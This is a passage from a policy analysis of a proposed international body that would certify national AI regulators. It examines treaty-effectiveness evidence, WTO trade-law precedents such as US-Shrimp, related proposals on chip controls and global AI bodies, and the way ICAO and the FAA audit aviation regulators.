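In a separate analysis more relevant to the IAIO, the researchers compared four design features across treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with greater effectiveness. This favours the enforcement clause over a regime with no penalties. However, the comparison does not isolate trade restrictions, and the review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as an example of enforcement, alongside fines and legal penalties. Governments also choose which treaties to enforce, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. The penalties would then explain less of the treaties' success than they appear to.

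Oversight mechanisms showed no such association with success. The IAIO's main job would be a form of oversight, so this suggests that its audits would achieve little without consequences. Some human rights treaties even seem to do harm, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest this is because repressive governments sign them for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. A government could treat an AI certificate the same way and maintain a regulator that exists mostly on paper.

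Treaties from smaller forums also seemed to have larger effects, perhaps because negotiators in large meetings weaken the text to satisfy everybody. This fits the idea of starting the IAIO with a few states. Hoffman's results on timing are harder to fit with the proposal. He reports much smaller effects from ratification than from signing, and none from a treaty's entry into force. He takes this as a sign that treaties work mostly by changing norms while governments negotiate. If he is right, a regime that depends on legal penalties is relying on the weaker mechanism.

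### The trade-law argument

Restricting trade with uncertified countries could be effective and still break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), WTO members have promised not to ban imports from or exports to one another (Article XI) and not to favour one member's goods over another's (Article I). An agreement among certified states would not release them from these promises to uncertified WTO members.

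In an appendix to the 2023 report, Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions are compatible with trade law on the face of it. They rely on these provisions:

- GATT Article XX allows measures necessary to protect human life or health. Article XIV of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) does the same for services.
- GATT Article XXI lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, and GATS has a similar exception.
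- The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) allows rules that make products safe or meet national security requirements, and gives international standards a special status.

Earlier WTO disputes established the test for whether a measure is "necessary" under the health exceptions. Judges consider how important the protected interest is, how much the restriction contributes to it and how severely it limits trade. They then ask whether the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure. Trager and colleagues think AI controls would probably pass as long as they reduce the risk effectively. Few judges would dispute the importance of preventing a catastrophe, but it is much harder to show that a regime with no record helps prevent one. A complaining country could also easily argue that testing each model and admitting the safe ones would be less restrictive.

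### How the United States certified other countries' shrimp rules

WTO judges have ruled on an import ban tied to the certification of foreign regulatory programmes. The case, usually called *US-Shrimp*, concerned sea turtles that die in shrimp nets. In 1987 the United States issued rules requiring its shrimp trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape, or to limit how long they towed their nets in certain areas.

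Congress extended the policy to foreign fleets in November 1989. Section 609 of Public Law 101-162 banned imports of shrimp caught with equipment that could harm turtles, unless the US government had certified the country that caught it. A country could be certified if its fishing posed no threat to turtles. Otherwise it had to show that it had a regulatory programme comparable to the American one, including "a credible enforcement effort" with monitoring and sanctions. The State Department was therefore judging foreign regulators, much as the IAIO would, although it was one government applying its own standard.

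At first the ban covered only 14 countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, which had three years to adapt. In December 1995 an American court ordered the State Department to apply it to the whole world by 1 May 1996, so other exporters had four months. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO in October 1996. A panel ruled in their favour in May 1998, reasoning that measures of this type threatened the multilateral trading system, and the United States appealed.

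The Appellate Body, which hears appeals in WTO disputes, reached the same result for very different reasons. In the WTO's *United States* (1998), it agreed that Section 609 served to conserve an exhaustible natural resource, one of the aims Article XX permits. It also found that making market access depend on another country's policies was not automatically unlawful, since a rule against that would make most of Article XX's exceptions useless.

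The United States lost because of Article XX's opening words, known as the chapeau. They forbid a government to apply an otherwise permitted measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail", or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. American officials had certified a country only if its programme was essentially the same as theirs, whatever the conditions in its waters. They had also refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used an approved turtle excluder device, which the Appellate Body found difficult to reconcile with the aim of saving turtles. The United States had negotiated a turtle convention within the Americas but had not seriously tried to negotiate with the four Asian countries, and it had given the Caribbean group more time and more help with the equipment.

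The certification procedure was just as much of a problem. The Appellate Body called it "singularly informal and casual". An applicant country had no formal hearing or opportunity to answer objections. If it failed, it received no notice or reasons, had no right of appeal, and learned of the result only because its name was missing from a published list.

*Understanding the WTO*, a guide to the organization, stresses that the United States lost because it discriminated between members, not because it wanted to protect the environment. Some governments thought the judges had conceded far too much. *WTO Appellate Body assailed for usurping jurisdiction* (Raghavan, 1998) reported that when WTO members met to adopt the decision, they accused the Appellate Body of taking over their rights and ruling on political grounds.

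The United States kept Section 609 and rewrote its guidelines in July 1999. A country could qualify without requiring turtle excluder devices if its own programme was comparably effective. Officials had to take account of local fishing conditions. If a country seemed unlikely to qualify, they had to explain why, suggest what it could do and consider any further information it sent. The United States also took part in talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

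Malaysia challenged the revised scheme and lost. In *United States* (2001), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may require a foreign programme to be "comparable in effectiveness" to its own, because the exporting country can then choose rules that suit its conditions. Malaysia had also argued that the United States must conclude an international agreement before imposing a ban. The Appellate Body required only serious, good-faith efforts to reach one, and comparable efforts with each group of countries, because requiring an agreement would have let any country in the negotiations veto the ban by refusing to sign. Its approval depended on the United States continuing those efforts.

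The trade-law scholar Howse argues that if trade law strongly restricts unilateral measures, countries have a reason to hold out in negotiations, which may make cooperation less likely.

### What the shrimp case means for the IAIO

The 2001 ruling is probably the best precedent the IAIO could hope for. It lets a government tie imports to the quality of another country's regulation, and an international standard would avoid some of the unilateralism that counted against the United States in 1998. But the turtle scheme had some legal advantages that an AI scheme would lack, and the proposal in the 2023 report has faults very similar to a few of the turtle scheme's original ones.

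The United States defended its turtle ban under the exception for natural resources, which covers measures "relating to" conservation. An AI regime would have to use the exception for human life and health, which requires the measure to be necessary. The Appellate Body never decided whether the ban met that stricter condition, because it didn't need to.

The refusal of safely caught shrimp is a more serious warning. Certified states would reject a model trained in an uncertified state even if the laboratory that made it passed every safety test. A defender of the IAIO could answer that an inspector can see a turtle excluder device on a net, whereas nobody can tell from a finished model how honestly its developer tested and secured it. That is a good reason to care about the regulator, but a WTO panel might still expect an exception for developers that admit outside inspectors. The American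 guidelines of 1999 allowed imports of shrimp that boats from uncertified countries had caught with approved devices. An equivalent exception for AI would require someone abroad to judge individual companies, a task that jurisdictional certification leaves to national authorities.

Trager and colleagues want countries to choose their own regulatory mechanism, which fits the idea of comparable effectiveness, but their sample licences fit it less well. If the IAIO required countries to license models at exactly 10^24 operations and data centres at 1,000 chips, it would come close to demanding essentially the same programme everywhere. A country with one small laboratory might control the same risks more simply.

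The 2023 report allows a few aligned states to begin and others to join later. The *US-Shrimp* rulings do not forbid this, but they suggest that the founders should offer excluded exporters comparable negotiations before restricting their products, along with similar deadlines and help. The rulings also make the 2023 report's lack of any procedure for suspension or appeal seem more important, because a government that lost its certificate without a hearing could point to the same defects that the Appellate Body condemned in 1998.

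### Is AI sold over the internet a good or a service?

The shrimp rulings concern goods. Chips are goods, and so are robots that run AI models. Using a model over the internet, as the hospital group does when it pays a foreign laboratory for each query, looks much more like buying a service. A downloaded model falls somewhere between the two, and WTO members have never agreed on how to classify such digital products. Trager and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all, given the lack of specific commitments, but they assume that it does.

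Whether AI counts as a good or a service matters because countries have promised less about services. GATT's ban on import restrictions covers goods in general. Under GATS, a country must give foreign suppliers market access and equal treatment with its own companies only in the sectors listed in its schedule of commitments. An importing state that had listed no relevant sector would be fairly free to keep foreign AI services out. It would be less free to admit services from certified countries while refusing others, since GATS generally forbids favouring one member over another, even in unlisted sectors. To do that, it would need to rely on the exceptions in Article XIV, whose opening words closely resemble the GATT wording applied in *US-Shrimp*.

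Old commitments can also cover new technology. In a dispute cited in the appendix, the Appellate Body ruled in 2009 that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings extended to music sent over the internet. By the same reasoning, a country that listed computer services in the 1990s may have opened its market to today's AI services.

The appendix also cites a 2005 case in which Antigua and Barbuda challenged American restrictions on online gambling. The Appellate Body accepted that the restrictions were necessary to protect public morals. But the United States failed to meet the requirements of the chapeau, because it had not shown that it applied the restrictions equally to domestic companies offering remote bets on horse races. A government that barred uncertified AI services while supervising its own laboratories loosely would face a similar objection.

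### Would the IAIO's standards count as international?

Under the TBT Agreement, WTO judges presume that a product rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if a government adopted it for a legitimate purpose, such as safety, and based it on a relevant international standard. A country that challenges the rule then has to prove otherwise. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could set such standards.

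Whether an IAIO would count as an international standardizing body under the TBT Agreement depends on who may join. The Agreement describes an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2012, in a dispute about American "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-protection agreement among several countries as an international standardizing organization, because new countries could join only by invitation and the existing parties had to agree on each one. An IAIO that countries could join only at its founders' invitation would probably fail for the same reason, however good its standards were. GATS similarly requires open membership where it refers to the standards of international organizations.

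The founders could solve this by separating membership from certification. Any WTO member could help write the standards, but only countries that passed an audit would be certified. However, Trager and colleagues expect aligned states to share sensitive technical knowledge more readily in a small group. An open body would have to write rules for frontier models with rival states taking part, or accept some rules from the leading states without a full explanation of why they were needed.

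Openness would not remove every difficulty. The TBT Agreement covers products and the processes used to make them, but not services. It might cover a rule about how developers must test the model inside a medical robot. It seems less likely to cover a rule that the country of origin must have a competent AI regulator, because that rule is about a government rather than a product or process.

### The security exception

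If these arguments failed, governments could still invoke the national security exception in GATT Article XXI. It appears to let each state judge its own security needs, but only for measures that concern nuclear materials, arms or supplies for a military establishment, or that are taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". Keeping chips from a foreign army's suppliers fits that list fairly well, but a permanent ban on civilian AI products from every country with a weak regulator does not. A security argument for such a ban is also awkward because the proposal deliberately leaves out military AI.

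States cannot simply declare that the exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that panels may examine whether an emergency exists. In December 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium fell under the exception. A separate paragraph of Article XXI protects action a state takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. A binding Security Council resolution would therefore give the restrictions a much stronger legal basis, but any permanent member could veto it.

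Even a clear violation might have few consequences inside the WTO. In December 2019, the Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases, after the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that lost before a panel could from then on appeal to a body that could not hear the case, which left the ruling without force. Some members, including the European Union and China, set up an alternative appeal procedure among themselves in 2020, but the United States did not join. An uncertified country might therefore gain little from winning a case, and might prefer to retaliate with trade restrictions of its own. For small members such as Castria and Dorland, retaliation by a country with a market as large as Magna's would be another disadvantage of staying certified.

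## Which versions of the idea have been published?

Other researchers besides Trager and colleagues have suggested that an international body should judge how well countries regulate AI. In July 2023, a few weeks before Trager and colleagues' report came out, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described an organization that might monitor national regulators, and suggested that states could refuse AI from countries it had not certified. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that countries without an approved system of AI regulation should be unable to import the most advanced chips. Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025.

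The three proposals come from connected groups. Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both 2023 papers, and Belfield belonged to the same Cambridge research centre as another author of the 2023 report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the idea than if three unconnected groups had proposed it.

| Proposal | Who would face an audit | What an uncertified state could lose | Who could join | Legal form |
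|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | National laws and regulators; companies if their home state asks | Sales of AI products to certified states; optionally, purchases of chips and models | Any state that meets the standards, perhaps after a small group starts | Independent non-profit in the outline; UN agency or public-private partnership as alternatives |
| Ho and colleagues | Possibly national regulators; possibly large data centres | Possibly access to AI or computing power, or sales of AI to other states | Ideally all states, though a small group might act first | Intergovernmental or mixed |
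| Belfield | Companies and data centres, and apparently national regimes too | Large purchases of state-of-the-art AI chips | Probably American allies, without China | International agency, backed by a separate agreement on chips |

### An organization that might monitor states

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, listed eight jobs that international bodies might do for AI, from safety research to controlling chips, and grouped them into four possible institutions. One of these, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards for advanced models, help governments apply them and perhaps check compliance. Ho and colleagues did not set out to design a certification scheme.

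If governments' rules merely fail to match, Ho and colleagues think shared standards and practical help could be enough, without checks on compliance. Monitoring becomes useful when governments have a reason to undercut one another, because each then wants proof that the others are keeping their promises.

The least intrusive kind of monitoring would let governments report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A somewhat more intrusive kind would examine each jurisdiction's rules and sometimes their enforcement, as in aviation, shipping and finance. Under the most intrusive kind, an agency would detect and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Auditing regulators is a compromise, since it gives better evidence than a government's own report and requires less access than inspecting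 a data centre.

The organization would achieve little if states ignored it, so Ho and colleagues list reasons to take part. A government might share the concern about the risks, or want money and technical help. Many countries that are not full members of the FATF follow its standards because they think it is in their interest. Participants could also receive computing power or access to AI models, possibly from another of the four institutions, the Frontier AI Collaborative. It would develop or acquire advanced models and distribute them.

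Unlike import rules, shared models would give even countries that export no AI a reason to join. But an institution that distributes powerful general-purpose models may spread the capabilities that the standards exist to control, a danger that import rules don't create. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that the Collaborative would need strict controls on its models.

They devote one sentence to import restrictions on uncertified countries, comparing them to the way states refuse flights from countries without certification by the International Civil Aviation Organization. The comparison is a little loose, because that organization publishes how far each state complies with its standards, and governments decide for themselves which airlines to admit.

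Ho and colleagues leave most of the other choices open. They want the rules to cover every country, especially those with frontier developers. But large groups of governments write standards slowly, and a model at the frontier one year may be outdated and widely available the next. They conclude only that the organization "may be valuable" if advanced AI threatens the whole world and countries cannot protect themselves with technical defences alone. The 2023 report took one possibility they mention, monitoring jurisdictions and using import rules to back up the monitoring, and worked it out in detail.

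### Belfield's agency and the Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield starts with national regulation of training runs above a compute threshold, which several governments had set at around 10^26 operations. Companies would notify their government before such a run, protect the model from theft and submit it to independent tests. An International AI Agency (IAIA) would then develop common standards from these national rules, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, help countries share the benefits of AI.

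Unlike the IAIO, the IAIA would grow out of work that governments' AI safety institutes had already begun. These institutes test advanced models, and Belfield expects them to compare their results, agree on how best to run particular tests and gradually turn those agreements into standards. The process might take years or decades.

Belfield is less consistent about whom the IAIA would judge. In the abstract, the IAIA must certify a state's system of frontier AI regulation before the state can import advanced chips, which is jurisdictional certification. Later, Belfield writes that the IAIO would certify jurisdictions while the IAIA would monitor companies and facilities, but adds that the difference is a matter of degree.

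The choice between auditing regulators and inspecting laboratories could still change the result. Suppose a laboratory in Arvenia conceals a training run, and the country's regulator discovers it and punishes the laboratory. An auditor of regulators might well be impressed, while an inspector of laboratories would record a violation. In a country with no AI industry and no AI law, the inspector would find nothing wrong, but the auditor would probably fail the country. This second case matters for chip sales, because a country that wants its first large shipment of chips has no frontier facility to inspect. The IAIA would have to judge its laws and regulator in advance, whatever method it used elsewhere.

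Members of Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country that the IAIA had not found compliant. They could reconsider if the country came into compliance. Belfield models the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows states to supply nuclear material and processing equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards, which are checks against military use.

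Few governments would have to agree to this. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the production of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and many steps in the process have only one supplier. By comparison, each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agreement would also not restrict ordinary electronics. In earlier work, Belfield and co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

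Members would need to stop buyers in approved countries from passing chips on to others. As with the 2023 report's optional register, each chip would have a unique identifier, and companies would report every transfer. Belfield thinks a register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would check the records against random samples, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any chips that disappeared.

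Later generations of chips could help a verifier confirm where they are. The verifier would send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time its reply. Moving the chip 1,000 kilometres farther away would delay the reply by at least 6.7 milliseconds, because no signal travels faster than light. Belfield also describes chips that would stop working without regular outside approval, which would make smuggled chips much less useful.

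Belfield doubts that China would join the IAIA, because China is a rival of the United States and objects to American chip controls, and because Western countries fear espionage. An agency made up of American allies seems more likely. Belfield argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would still be less hostile to China than the chip controls in force at the time, because it would give China a way to regain access to chips. But China might see little value in the offer if it had to admit inspectors from an agency that its rivals controlled.

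Other countries could complain that the agreement divides the world into states that may build powerful AI and states that may not, much as critics of the NPT object to its division over nuclear weapons. Belfield thinks large chip importers without an effective regulator, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent losing access to chips. Sanctions also encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries. In 2024 Belfield judged that smuggling was relatively small and that countries trying to build their own supply chains were years, if not decades, from success.

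### Whom chip sanctions and import bans can hurt

The 2023 report includes both import rules and export controls, but its outline of the regime requires participating states to adopt import rules and makes the link between certification and chip exports optional. Belfield makes chip restrictions the main sanction, so a different set of countries has something to lose.

A country that sells AI products abroad can lose a lot from an import ban. The ban would hardly affect a Gulf state that buys chips to serve its own ministries and companies, but a chip sanction could end its plans for new data centres. A country with its own advanced chip industry and a large home market could withstand both. Neither threat would affect a country that doesn't export AI or build large data centres, so its government would need some other reason to set up a regulator.

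The sanctions also harm different groups in the countries that impose them. An import ban deprives consumers of foreign products, but the countries' own AI companies may welcome the loss of competition. A chip sanction takes customers away from their chipmakers. Governments might therefore find domestic support for an import ban but face a well-funded lobby against a chip sanction.

Chip sanctions can slow the training of any AI model, including one that a company trains for use at home, which an import ban would not directly affect. Customs officers can also stop a crate of chips more easily than a file. But a company in an uncertified country could avoid the sanction by renting computing power abroad. Members would have to prevent this, and Belfield's early steps include reports by cloud companies on large computing jobs for foreign customers.

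An import ban would also take effect much sooner than a chip sanction. If Arvenia lost its certificate and its customers applied the ban, it could lose its $10 billion in annual AI exports almost at once. A chip sanction would work more slowly because Arvenia's larger data centre would keep its 2,500 chips, which need about 35 days for a run of 3 x 10^24 operations. Suppose a new generation of chips appears every two years and works twice as fast as the last. After four years, a foreign data centre with 2,500 new chips could finish the same run in less than nine days. Belfield uses this effect to argue that stockpiling chips is difficult, because a company with old chips soon cannot compete at the frontier.

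Arvenia could still make progress through better algorithms and data. If these improved 1.9-fold a year, the slower of the two rates estimated earlier, its old chips could produce a model in year four that would have needed 13 times as many operations at the start. A chip sanction is therefore better at keeping an uncertified country away from the frontier than at denying it a capability that already exists elsewhere.

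Belfield concedes that the proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if training runs stopped getting larger. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained record-setting models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is some evidence of significant algorithmic improvement.

### Clubs, private bodies and a second audit

Trager and colleagues also discuss variants of their design, including a club of aligned countries that would set standards for its members without waiting for global agreement. The club could start sooner because it would have fewer members. They would also be more willing to trust one another's judgement when they could not share technical information. But countries outside the club would have less respect for its standards and less reason to follow them.

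These versions could coexist. All participating states could meet a global minimum, while aligned states applied stricter rules through regional standards bodies or trade agreements. Starting with a few states may also help the wider negotiations, according to Trager and colleagues. If those states can go ahead by themselves, a country holding out for concessions has less power to block everyone else.

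Ho and colleagues worry that countries that had no part in the early decisions may be harder to enlist later. Both effects seem plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether new members can change the rules. Founders that have already reorganized their own regulators may not want to reopen the negotiations.

A club, like a global regime, could have a private or mixed governing body. Trager and colleagues name the International Accounting Standards Board as one model and stress the value of a permanent secretariat independent of the members. The accounting precedent is limited, since that board writes standards for companies' accounts and does not decide whether a government has failed. But Trager and colleagues treat standard-setting and certification as separate functions, so states could leave the technical standards to a private body and give an intergovernmental one the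 more sensitive job of judging countries.

A leading AI state might run its own audits of other countries in addition to the IAIO's, as the United States does in aviation. Trager and colleagues expect a government to want this when it has technical knowledge it will not share with the IAIO or other states. For example, American officials might discover a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards and want to know whether foreign regulators could detect it.

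Arvenia would then need two approvals to sell in the United States. If it failed the American audit, officials might be unable to explain why without revealing the secret. Arvenia would then be in much the same position as the countries that the United States once refused, without giving reasons, to certify for shrimp exports. The IAIO's certificate would also be less useful to every other member if the largest market did not accept it as sufficient.

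### Recognizing one another's certificates

Some proposals use certificates but do not certify states. Under mutual recognition, governments accept one another's approvals of companies or products. Tshilidzi Marwala argued for this in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by United Nations University in March 2026. If an AI system met strong standards from an inclusive body such as the ISO, other jurisdictions would recognize its certificate. To enter a market, developers would also need "governance passports", which would be auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored their models.

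Marwala thinks a single global regulator is unlikely because governments regard AI as too important to give up control of it. Mutual recognition would let them keep their own regulatory systems, and countries with little regulatory capacity could rely on international standards without building a complex regulator.

Mutual recognition would also treat a careful developer in a badly regulated country more fairly than jurisdictional certification would, because a laboratory with the right documents could sell its model even if its home regulator was weak. But the buyer's government still has to trust whoever checked the documents. If the checker answers to the laboratory's own government, the buyer again has to judge how good that government's supervision is. An IAIO could help by auditing the authorities whose certificates other countries are expected to accept.

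*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "regulatory interoperability" for deliberate overlap and consistency between rules, as when several countries write the same standard into their laws. Its plan for standards bodies includes a phase in which certification and assurance would unite the different systems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a related standards effort, Appia, which the company expects to provide common technical terms so that institutions in different countries can rely on one another's assessments. This would make mutual recognition easier, but Appia involves no penalty for a state with a weak regulator.

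### Private regulators in one country

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes certification within a single country. The government would authorize private bodies to supervise frontier developers that chose to opt in. Participating developers that met a heightened standard of care would receive a certificate and protection from tort liability (the legal responsibility to pay for harm) when customers misused their models. Developers that stayed out could be sued as usual.

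Ball wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Competition could tempt them to attract developers by being lenient, so the plan includes safeguards against this. Ball would certify the company instead of individual models, partly because developers update models so often that a rule based on a particular model soon becomes outdated.

Like the IAIO, the government in this plan would oversee the regulators and leave them to supervise the companies, but no outside body would judge the government. If a country with this system applied to the IAIO, the auditors would have to decide whether supervision that is voluntary for developers is good enough. Such supervision would fall short of the sample licences in the 2023 report, which are compulsory above their thresholds.

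### Binding rules for the most dangerous systems

The narrowest of these plans comes from the ICT4Peace Foundation. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes a binding international agreement on only two dangers: loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods, incident reports and mutual recognition. Each country would still decide everything else for itself, including rules on content, data and most uses of AI.

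Trager and colleagues use aviation as their main model, but Stauffacher thinks bank regulation is a better match. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left most other banking rules to each country. Regulators identify those banks partly by size and partly by judging how connected they are to others and how hard they would be to replace. Stauffacher would identify dangerous AI systems similarly, using a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations and evidence that the system's capabilities go well beyond the previous state of the art.

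In return for accepting binding rules, poorer countries would get help with adapting open models and building shared regional computing centres. Stauffacher argues that most states will reject rules that seem to protect the lead of those that already have the technology. The NPT offered a similar exchange, with peaceful nuclear technology as the reward, and many developing countries think the nuclear powers did not deliver enough of it. Stauffacher therefore wants the AI version to be funded from an early stage.

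The threshold for the binding rules may already be too high. It requires both a large amount of compute and exceptional capability, so the rules would not cover Anthropic's record-setting models below 10^26 operations. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Stauffacher wants to review the threshold regularly, could lower the compute requirement, but requiring only one of the two conditions would be safer.

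The obligations in Stauffacher's plan depend on what a system can do, and apply equally to American, Chinese and European developers. The plan does not include audits of the national authorities that would have to enforce them. An IAIO could audit these authorities using much shorter standards than those in the 2023 report, with fewer disagreements about what the standards should contain.

### Would OpenAI's global body certify states?

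Governments and companies have also suggested global bodies in much less detail. In 2024 a French government commission recommended a World AI Organization. According to Belfield, it would define binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, so it would deal with systems rather than the quality of national regulators.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters in Washington on 13 May 2026 that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States and including China. He spoke hours before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping began talks in Beijing. Lehane compared the body to the IAEA and said that governments could create it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, with AI safety institutes in other countries. The fullest account is a Bloomberg story, which Claims Journal reprinted as *OpenAI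 Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

That account does not involve certifying states. Linked institutes could agree on how to test models, or test them together, without judging a member's laws or regulator. The proposal resembles the early stages of Belfield's IAIA, except that Belfield thought China would probably stay outside.

Sam Altman added a condition on access in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed an American-led forum of government representatives and technical experts that would set standards, analyse risks and act as a check on AI laboratories. The forum would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Lehane (2026) repeated the proposal two weeks later in *The US is advancing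 AI safety through state and federal action*. The audits Lehane calls for are independent audits of companies under American law.

Withholding models would differ from an import ban or a chip shortage because it could take effect overnight, as it did for European users of two Anthropic models in June 2026, and would hurt countries that only buy AI. But a country that lost access could download open models, including several from leading Chinese developers, unless China joined the forum and restricted them too.

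Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, reported a renewed appeal by OpenAI for international coordination on 21 September, as the UN General Assembly was about to discuss AI. OpenAI has also promised to advocate compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and managing risk. These approaches would not require anyone to certify a state.

The condition in Altman's proposal might require jurisdictional certification, because somebody would have to decide which nations were following the rules. If the forum decided by examining each country's laws and regulator, that would amount to certification. If American officials decided alone, the arrangement would be closer to an ordinary export control, and other countries would have little say in how they lost or regained access.

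## What has happened where national regulators are already audited?

International bodies already audit national regulators in aviation, finance, shipping and medicines. Trager and colleagues cite the success of the first three schemes as a reason to think certification would work for AI. Aviation is the closest precedent, and its auditors publish a great deal about their results.

### How ICAO grades a state

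The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes minimum standards for civil aviation. National authorities apply them to pilots, airlines, aircraft and airports, and since 1999 ICAO has audited those authorities. ICAO had audited authorities in 187 states, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024. The six states it had not yet audited were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

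The auditors use a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition for those years, and mark an answer unsatisfactory if the state cannot give them enough evidence. The questions fall under eight "critical elements". Five cover what a state should have: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a properly funded authority, qualified staff, and technical guidance and tools. The other three cover how the authority licenses companies, monitors them and makes them correct safety problems.

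A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. Every question counts equally, so good laws can make up for weak enforcement. Suppose 700 questions apply to a country, 450 about what it has in place and 250 about what it does. If it satisfies the auditors on 390 of the 450 and 100 of the 250, it scores 490 / 700, or 70 per cent. That is slightly above the world average, although the country fails most of the questions about its supervision in practice. ICAO calculates a separate score for the three practical elements, which in this case would be 40 per cent.

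Auditors can also declare a significant safety concern when a state lets an airline or another licence holder keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements, putting international flights at immediate risk. The finding is about the state's supervision and does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe, according to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page.

ICAO has target scores but does not issue certificates. A state far below the target remains a member, and its airlines can fly wherever other governments let them. The IAIO would go further by deciding which states pass.

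The average score reached 69 per cent in 2025, ICAO reported in July 2026. Progress has been slow. Among the 159 states that ICAO examined under its current method, the average rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024, and at that pace it would need another fifty years to reach 100. The gains were also uneven:

| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
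| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| State authority and its functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and approvals | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points on the five elements that cover what a state has in place, and by 3.7 points on the three that cover what it does. States found it much easier to train staff and write regulations than to make companies fix known problems. In western and central Africa, states average 83 per cent for aviation law but only 36 per cent for resolving safety problems.

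Some scores are also old. In ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), Serkan Simitcioglu, who helps run the audits, sees "a clear need" to explore time limits on old results, though ICAO has made no decision. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and many colleagues, including Trager, propose a stricter rule for audits of AI companies, under which a finding would lapse automatically once its key assumptions no longer held. An IAIO certificate would need a similar rule.

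### How Mexico lost its rating and regained it

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign regulators in 1992, several years before ICAO's audits became compulsory. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* page, the programme assesses countries rather than individual airlines, and it uses ICAO's eight elements. It had three grades until 2000, when the FAA merged the lower two. The FAA now places countries that meet ICAO's standards in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2, whereas ICAO's audits do not set a pass mark.

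The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021 and found several failures to meet the minimum standards. On 25 May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021) lists faults that can lead to this rating, such as untrained staff or poor inspection procedures, but does not specify which Mexico had.

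Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer American scrutiny, but could not add new ones. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names and flight codes, but they could still add flights of their own. A downgrade can therefore bring American airlines business, which gives foreign governments a reason to suspect the FAA's motives even when its findings are sound.

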